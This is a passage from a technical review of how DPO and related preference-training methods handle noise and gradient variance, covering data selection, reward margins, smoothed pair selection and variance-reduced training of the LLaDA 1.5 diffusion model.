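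In one test using existing labels from UltraFeedback, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. This suggests that a tenth of the data can be enough, but without a random tenth for comparison we can't tell how much the selection helped. Guo and colleagues call the labels human, although UltraFeedback's ratings came from an AI model.

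These experiments measured final quality, training loss and margins, but not gradient variance. The loss fell fastest on the top half, perhaps only because its pairs were easier to tell apart.

### Reward margins and wrong labels

A large reward gap can indicate a clear preference or a serious mistake by the reward model. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the reward model's margin with the policy's own:

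$$M_{AP}=|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)|-|\beta\Delta|.$$

A pair scores highly if the reward model rates the two responses very differently and the policy does not yet favour either. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model rated a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy favoured the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting the absolute margins gives a score of 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3, whereas subtracting the signed margins would give 11.7 and make the pair look extremely valuable.

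The DPO loss would give a pair with an implicit margin of −5.5 more than 99% of the maximum weight. Filtering removes that pair's contribution to the gradient, which the bounded coefficient only caps. But the same filter also removes pairs where the reward model is right and the policy strongly favours the wrong response, and these are the most useful pairs for training the policy.

Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels more often on pairs selected by the absolute-value score than on pairs selected by the signed score. Training Llama and Gemma models on the top 40% of pairs by absolute-value score also gave better benchmark results than the other selection rules tested. These results are evidence about label quality and the final model's performance, not about gradient noise.

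### Replacing a hard choice with a smooth average

When a prompt has several good and bad responses, a program can train on the hardest pair, which combines the good response the policy finds least likely with the bad one it finds most likely. A small change in the candidates can then switch the choice to a different pair with a very different gradient. In *RIMS* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a smooth average replaces this choice. If $s_i^w$ and $s_i^l$ are the log-probabilities of the good and bad responses, the loss uses

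$$\tilde s_w=-\frac1\tau\log\sum_i e^{-\tau s_i^w},\qquad \tilde s_l=\frac1\tau\log\sum_i e^{\tau s_i^l}.$$

Harder responses still get more weight, and $\tau$ controls how much more. Suppose two good responses have log-probabilities of −12.0 and −11.9. Hard selection trains only on the first. With $\tau=1$, the smooth version gives them weights of 0.525 and 0.475, which change only slightly if their order reverses.

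Tian and colleagues prove that smoothing lowers gradient variance if log-probabilities and gradients stay within fixed ranges and

$$p^2m^2>2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar g)+2\beta^2(D_w\delta_w+D_l\delta_l)^2.$$

On the left, $p$ is the minimum probability with which hard selection must choose each of two particular pairs, and $m$ is the minimum difference required between their average gradients. On the right, $\bar g$ is the gradient with equal weights, $D_w$ and $D_l$ limit how much gradients differ among the good and bad candidates, and $\delta_w$ and $\delta_l$ limit how far the smooth weights are from equal. The left side is a lower bound on the variance with hard selection, and the right side is an upper bound on the variance with smoothing, so the condition comes close to assuming the result.

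The condition also fails in the common case where all the good responses come from the same sampling process, and so do all the bad ones. Their numbering is then arbitrary, so the average gradient is the same whichever numbered pair hard selection picks, and $m$ is zero. Smoothing may still reduce variance here, but this theorem can't prove that it does.

In the experiments, models with 1.5 and 2 billion parameters were trained to answer questions using retrieved documents. The program identified good responses by checking them against known answers, so the pairs did not reflect human preferences. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers. The comparison method, RoseRAG, uses the hardest pair.

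| Benchmark | Qwen, hard choice | Qwen, RIMS | Gemma, hard choice | Gemma, RIMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 36.6% | 39.0% | 41.4% | 42.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 29.6% | 32.2% | 32.4% | 35.8% |
| MultiHopRAG | 45.4% | 52.6% | 58.2% | 59.0% |
| MuSiQue | 9.4% | 10.8% | 12.4% | 12.4% |

Each benchmark had 500 questions, so many of these gains are close to the sampling error. Much of the largest gain, on MultiHopRAG with Qwen, seems to come simply from using several responses. A plain average of four good and four bad responses reached 50.6%, compared with 52.4% for RIMS with the same number of responses. On HotPotQA, accuracy fell as the number of candidates increased, although averaging over more responses would normally reduce noise. Tian and colleagues suggest that larger groups dilute the hardest examples. They measured answer accuracy but not gradient variance.

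### Length normalisation, label smoothing and a squared loss

Other variants change the loss itself. SimPO, a method from 2024, drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. Its loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is now a target margin. If token gradients are roughly uncorrelated, the gradient of a 400-token response is about twice as long as that of a 100-token one. Dividing by length makes it half as long instead, so normalisation reverses the imbalance without removing it. It also stops shared opening tokens from cancelling when the responses differ in length. If the preferred response is shorter, the shared tokens become more likely, and if it is longer, they become less likely.

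Lanchantin and colleagues observed that length normalisation made GRPO less stable. They saw a similar trend when they added to DPO a length-normalised term that raises the probability of the preferred response. They suspect that normalisation favours short responses. These observations concern related losses, so they do not settle whether SimPO is more or less stable than DPO.

Label smoothing assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong and changes the coefficient to $\beta\,[(1-\varepsilon)-\sigma(\beta\Delta)]$. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, $\big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, which gives the margin a finite target. The table compares the coefficients for $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. A negative coefficient reduces the margin.

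| Margin $\Delta$ | DPO | DPO with label smoothing | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 50 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.002 | −30 |
| 60 | 0.0002 | −0.010 | −110 |

Label smoothing barely weakens the gradient from a pair that the policy gets badly wrong. Its main effect is to stop the policy from becoming too certain later in training. IPO does this much more strongly, since it pulls the margin back as soon as it passes 5. However, IPO's gradient coefficient is unbounded even though its target is bounded, so a mislabelled pair with a margin of −20 gets five times its starting weight, compared with less than twice in DPO. The absolute sizes matter less because changing the learning rate can offset them.

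These differences follow from the formulas, not from measurements of variance, stability or quality. Jiang and colleagues add that IPO has the same limitation as DPO, because it too depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

### Sudden divergence, clipping and batch size

Standard DPO does not need PPO's ratio clipping because it does not reweight samples from an older policy. *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization* (2025) treats gradient clipping as optional and reports no instability caused by preference training. Lanchantin and colleagues, however, found that their DPO runs often diverged suddenly.

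They found during tuning, rather than in a controlled comparison, that a larger epsilon in the Adam optimiser made these failures less common. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size plus epsilon, a small constant. If gradients have shrunk to $10^{-6}$, an epsilon of $10^{-8}$ leaves updates at about 99% of their full size, while an epsilon of $10^{-4}$ cuts them to about 1%. This matters in DPO because the coefficient shrinks as the policy learns, and Adam can scale the remaining noise back up, much as advantage whitening does late in training.

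Controlled tests of gradient-norm clipping in DPO are hard to find. Lanchantin and colleagues clipped at 1 with batches of 64 for maths, and at 0.1 with batches of 32 for chat, but did not vary the threshold or the batch size separately. The closest evidence is a stress test in *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without gradient clipping after reversing 30% of the labels. Plain DPO's gradient norms stayed bounded. A variant that reweights pairs without a cap had spikes orders of magnitude larger, and adding a cap removed them. This suggests that DPO's bounded coefficient can keep training stable without clipping, even when many labels are wrong.

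Limiting the influence of individual pairs may still improve the model. *CompassDPO* (2026), a safety-training method, uses a soft cap to reduce the influence of pairs with unusually high loss. On a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the cap improved both the win rate and resistance to attacks, and it helped more than the method's other change, which reduces conflicts between gradient directions. Unlike gradient-norm clipping, the cap acts before the batch is averaged, so it can weaken a few dominant pairs without shrinking the others' contributions.

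## Preference training of a diffusion language model: LLaDA 1.5

Unlike an ordinary language model, a diffusion language model can only estimate the log-probabilities that DPO needs, and the estimates are noisy. In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed how this noise affects DPO and proposed variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), which combines three ways of reducing the noise.

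### Estimating a probability by masking

An ordinary language model generates text from left to right. A masked diffusion model such as LLaDA starts with every position in the response hidden and fills in the tokens over multiple steps, often several at once and in any order. It learns to do this by predicting randomly hidden tokens from the prompt and the tokens that remain visible.

This flexibility makes a response's probability hard to calculate. An ordinary model has only one route to a given response, so a program can multiply the token probabilities along it. A diffusion model can reach the same response by an enormous number of routes, and the exact probability depends on all of them. Developers therefore use a lower bound on the log-probability, the evidence lower bound. For a response of $L$ tokens, Zhu and colleagues use

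$$\mathcal B_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb E_{\ell,\tilde y}\Big[\frac{L}{\ell}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid \tilde y,x)\Big]\le\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

To estimate the bound, a program picks a number $\ell$ between 1 and $L$, hides $\ell$ randomly chosen tokens to get the partly hidden response $\tilde y$, and has the model predict the hidden tokens.

Suppose a response has two tokens, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 when both are hidden and 0.9 when the other is visible. Hiding one token gives an estimate of $2\log0.9=-0.21$, and hiding both gives $2\log0.5=-1.39$. The average is −0.80, which in this example is also the exact log-probability, $\log(0.5\times0.9)$, but each estimate is off by 0.59.

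DPO needs four such estimates for each pair, one from the policy and one from the reference model for each response. The preference score is

$$s=\beta\big[\mathcal B_\theta(y_w)-\mathcal B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\big]-\beta\big[\mathcal B_\theta(y_l)-\mathcal B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big],$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(s)$, as in ordinary DPO.

### How noise becomes bias

The estimated score is correct on average, but the loss computed from it is not, because the loss is a curved function of the score. Suppose the true score is 0 and the estimate is either 2 or −2, with equal chance. The loss is then either 0.127 or 2.127, which averages to 1.127, while the loss at the true score is 0.693.

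The gradient is biased too. A pair's weight in the DPO gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-s)$, where $s$ is the pair's score. If the true score is 2, this factor is 0.12. Noisy estimates of 0 and 4 give 0.50 and 0.02, which average 0.26. If the true score is −2, the same noise lowers the factor from 0.88 to 0.74. Noise therefore gives too much weight to pairs the policy has already learned and too little to pairs it gets wrong.

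A larger batch of pairs doesn't remove this bias, because the program applies the curved loss to each pair before averaging. Averaging several estimates within each pair reduces it. With four independent estimates of ±2, the average loss falls to 0.807, so the error is about a quarter of what it was.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimated score $\hat s$ limits both problems:

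$$\text{bias of the loss}\le\mathbb E\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}\Big],\qquad \text{added variance per pair}\le4\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)\big].$$

The proof uses the fact that the slope of the loss never exceeds 1, so an error in the score cannot cause a larger error in the loss. The bounds are loose. In the example with estimates of ±2, the bias is 0.434, but the theorem's bound is 2. Because the second derivative of the loss never exceeds 1/4, the bias is also at most one eighth of the variance, which gives a tighter bound of 0.5 here. Both bounds guarantee that the bias vanishes as the score's variance goes to zero, but not that every reduction in variance reduces the bias.

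A similar theorem for the gradient assumes that the gradients have a maximum length, and its bounds also depend on how noisy the gradient of the score is.

### Reducing the noise in the score

The simplest way to reduce the variance is to draw more samples. Averaging $n$ independent estimates of a bound divides the variance by $n$ but multiplies the computation by roughly $n$. LLaDA 1.5 uses $n = 8$.

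VRPO also spends the budget differently. Each estimate involves two random choices, the noise level (how much of the response to hide) and the mask (which tokens to hide). With $a$ noise levels and $b$ masks at each, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mathcal B})=\frac{V_{\text{level}}}{a}+\frac{V_{\text{mask}}}{ab}.$$

For a fixed budget $ab$, the second term stays the same, so variance is lowest when every estimate uses a new noise level. If $V_{\text{level}}=8$ and $V_{\text{mask}}=4$, four levels with one mask each give a variance of 3, while one level with four masks gives 9. This holds whenever the draws are independent. According to *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025), most of the variance comes from the noise level, so the split should matter in practice. The paper also replaces random levels with fixed ones. In the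 two-token example, hiding one token once and both tokens once always gives the right average, but for long responses a few fixed levels only approximate it.

Finally, VRPO uses the same noise levels and masks for the policy and the reference model. A mask that makes the response hard to predict lowers both estimates, so much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the reference model gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.4 when both are hidden and 0.85 when the other is visible, its estimates are −1.83 and −0.33. With shared masks, the difference between policy and reference is either 0.45 or 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with 0.96 for separate masks.

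Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling, a term that usually refers to draws chosen so that their errors go in opposite directions. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) uses the more standard name, common random numbers. The proof that sharing helps assumes that the two models' estimates are positively correlated. This is very plausible early in training, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and shared masks then make every difference between their estimates exactly zero. The correlation may weaken as the policy changes, and if it became negative, sharing would add noise.

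Sharing masks between the policy and the reference model makes the weight on each pair more accurate, but it doesn't reduce the noise in the policy's own gradient. This is because the reference model is fixed and contributes nothing to the gradient of the score. A larger budget and a better split reduce the error in both the weight and the gradient.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) describes these techniques as unbiased, which is true of the score, but the loss remains biased as long as any noise is left.

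### Training and ablations

Zhu and colleagues started from LLaDA 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. They trained it for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs, about a third of them creative writing. Reward models helped select the data, and stronger language models wrote some of the preferred responses. Training took about 405 hours of H100 GPU time, and they put the total compute at less than 0.5% of that used for pretraining.

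The table compares the original model with versions trained using different sampling settings. GSM8K tests school maths, HumanEval tests programming and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The last column is the average score across these three, Arena-Hard and three other tests of maths, science and code.

| Noise levels × masks | Score variance | Gradient variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard | Average of seven |
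|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 62.2 | 10.0 | 45.2 |
| 1 × 1 | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 | 46.4 |
| 4 × 1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 | 47.9 |
| 8 × 1 (LLaDA 1.5) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 | 48.4 |
| 2 × 2 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 66.2 | 13.4 | 47.2 |
| 1 × 4 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 64.8 | 13.8 | 46.5 |
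| 4 × 1, masks not shared | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 | 47.1 |

LLaDA 1.5 gained 3.1 points on average over the original model. Training with a single estimate per bound gained only 1.1 points, so the larger budget accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement. Accuracy on the MATH problems rose by only 0.4 points, though, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell from 37.0 to 35.7.

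The comparison between 4 × 1 and 1 × 4 is the best evidence that lower variance improves the model, because both use the same amount of computation. Spreading the estimates over four noise levels cut gradient variance from 4.7 to 2.5 and gave better results on all nine benchmarks in the ablation. The evidence for using more estimates is weaker, since eight estimates take about eight times as much computation as one. The ablation does not test whether using that computation on more preference pairs would have worked better.

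Without shared masks, the variance of the estimated score rose about a thousandfold, yet the benchmark average fell by only 0.8 points and the Arena-Hard result improved. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks may expose the model to more varied data. A simpler explanation is that the DPO gradient is scaled by $\sigma(-s)$, which always lies between 0 and 1. With a standard deviation of about 47, the estimated score $s$ is usually so far from zero that this factor is close to either 0 or 1, almost at random. Roughly half the pairs then contribute almost nothing at each step, but the others still push the model in the right direction. Gradient variance rose only about fourfold, which fits the modest loss of quality much better than the thousandfold rise in score variance does.

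The measurements are also rough. In theory, using four estimates instead of one should cut the variance to a quarter, but the measured score variance fell to a twentieth. Zhu and colleagues used 128 preference pairs and recorded gradients from a single layer. They report one result per setting with no error bars, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop from 51.2% to 47.0% amounts to seven problems. They also tuned the text-generation settings separately for the original model and LLaDA 1.5 on each benchmark. The ablations make a link between gradient variance and quality likely, but they do not establish how strong it is.

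### Later tests and alternatives

Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found independent support for VRPO in *AR-MAP*, where they trained the 8-billion-parameter diffusion model SDAR separately with plain DPO and with VRPO, using eight estimates per bound for VRPO. The model averaged 70.3 over six benchmarks with VRPO and 66.7 with plain DPO. Most of the improvement came from two chat tests judged by GPT-4o-mini and a truthfulness test, while maths scores rose by about a point or less.

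Lin and colleagues also found a way to avoid the noisy estimates. SDAR's developers had built it from an ordinary Qwen3 model, so Lin and colleagues trained that model with standard DPO, where the log-probabilities are exact. They then multiplied the resulting change in its parameters by two to four and added it to SDAR's parameters, which raised the average to 72.2. The approach needs an ordinary model with matching parameters, which LLaDA lacks because its developers trained it from scratch.

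Jindal and colleagues extended VRPO to feedback that labels single responses as good or bad, and proved similar bounds. They also subtracted a baseline, the batch's average difference between policy and reference estimates. In three settings, this raised the win rate against the original LLaDA model by 5 to 9 percentage points. Because their baseline is inside a nonlinear function, it also changes the average gradient, which a REINFORCE baseline does not. Lower variance may therefore not be the main reason for the improvement.

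Developers have chosen different sampling budgets. *DIFFA-2* (2026), on an audio model, uses VRPO with four estimates and shared masks. *LLaDA2.0* (2025), on models with up to 100 billion parameters, reports DPO on 1.5 million pairs with only one estimate per bound. A single estimate evidently works at that scale, though more estimates might have produced a better model.

Noise can be more harmful in GRPO than in DPO, because GRPO computes its probability ratio by exponentiating the difference between two log-likelihood estimates. If the true log-ratio is 0 and two noisy estimates of it are 2 and −2, the resulting ratios are 7.39 and 0.14, which average 3.76 instead of 1. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the bias and variance bounds to this case and argues that such overestimates can make gradients explode.

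Researchers disagree about whether more estimates would be enough to keep such training stable. In *DARE*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared several reinforcement learning methods for diffusion models using verifiable rewards, and found that those based on the lower bound were more prone to sudden collapse. They attribute this mainly to noise from too few estimates. *GDSD* (2026) reports that training can work with as few as four estimates, and attributes the collapses to the bias from using the bound in place of the true log-probability. Zhu and colleagues consider the gap between the two negligible in a well-trained model. If the gap does cause collapses, VRPO cannot prevent them, because averaging more estimates only brings the result closer to the bound.
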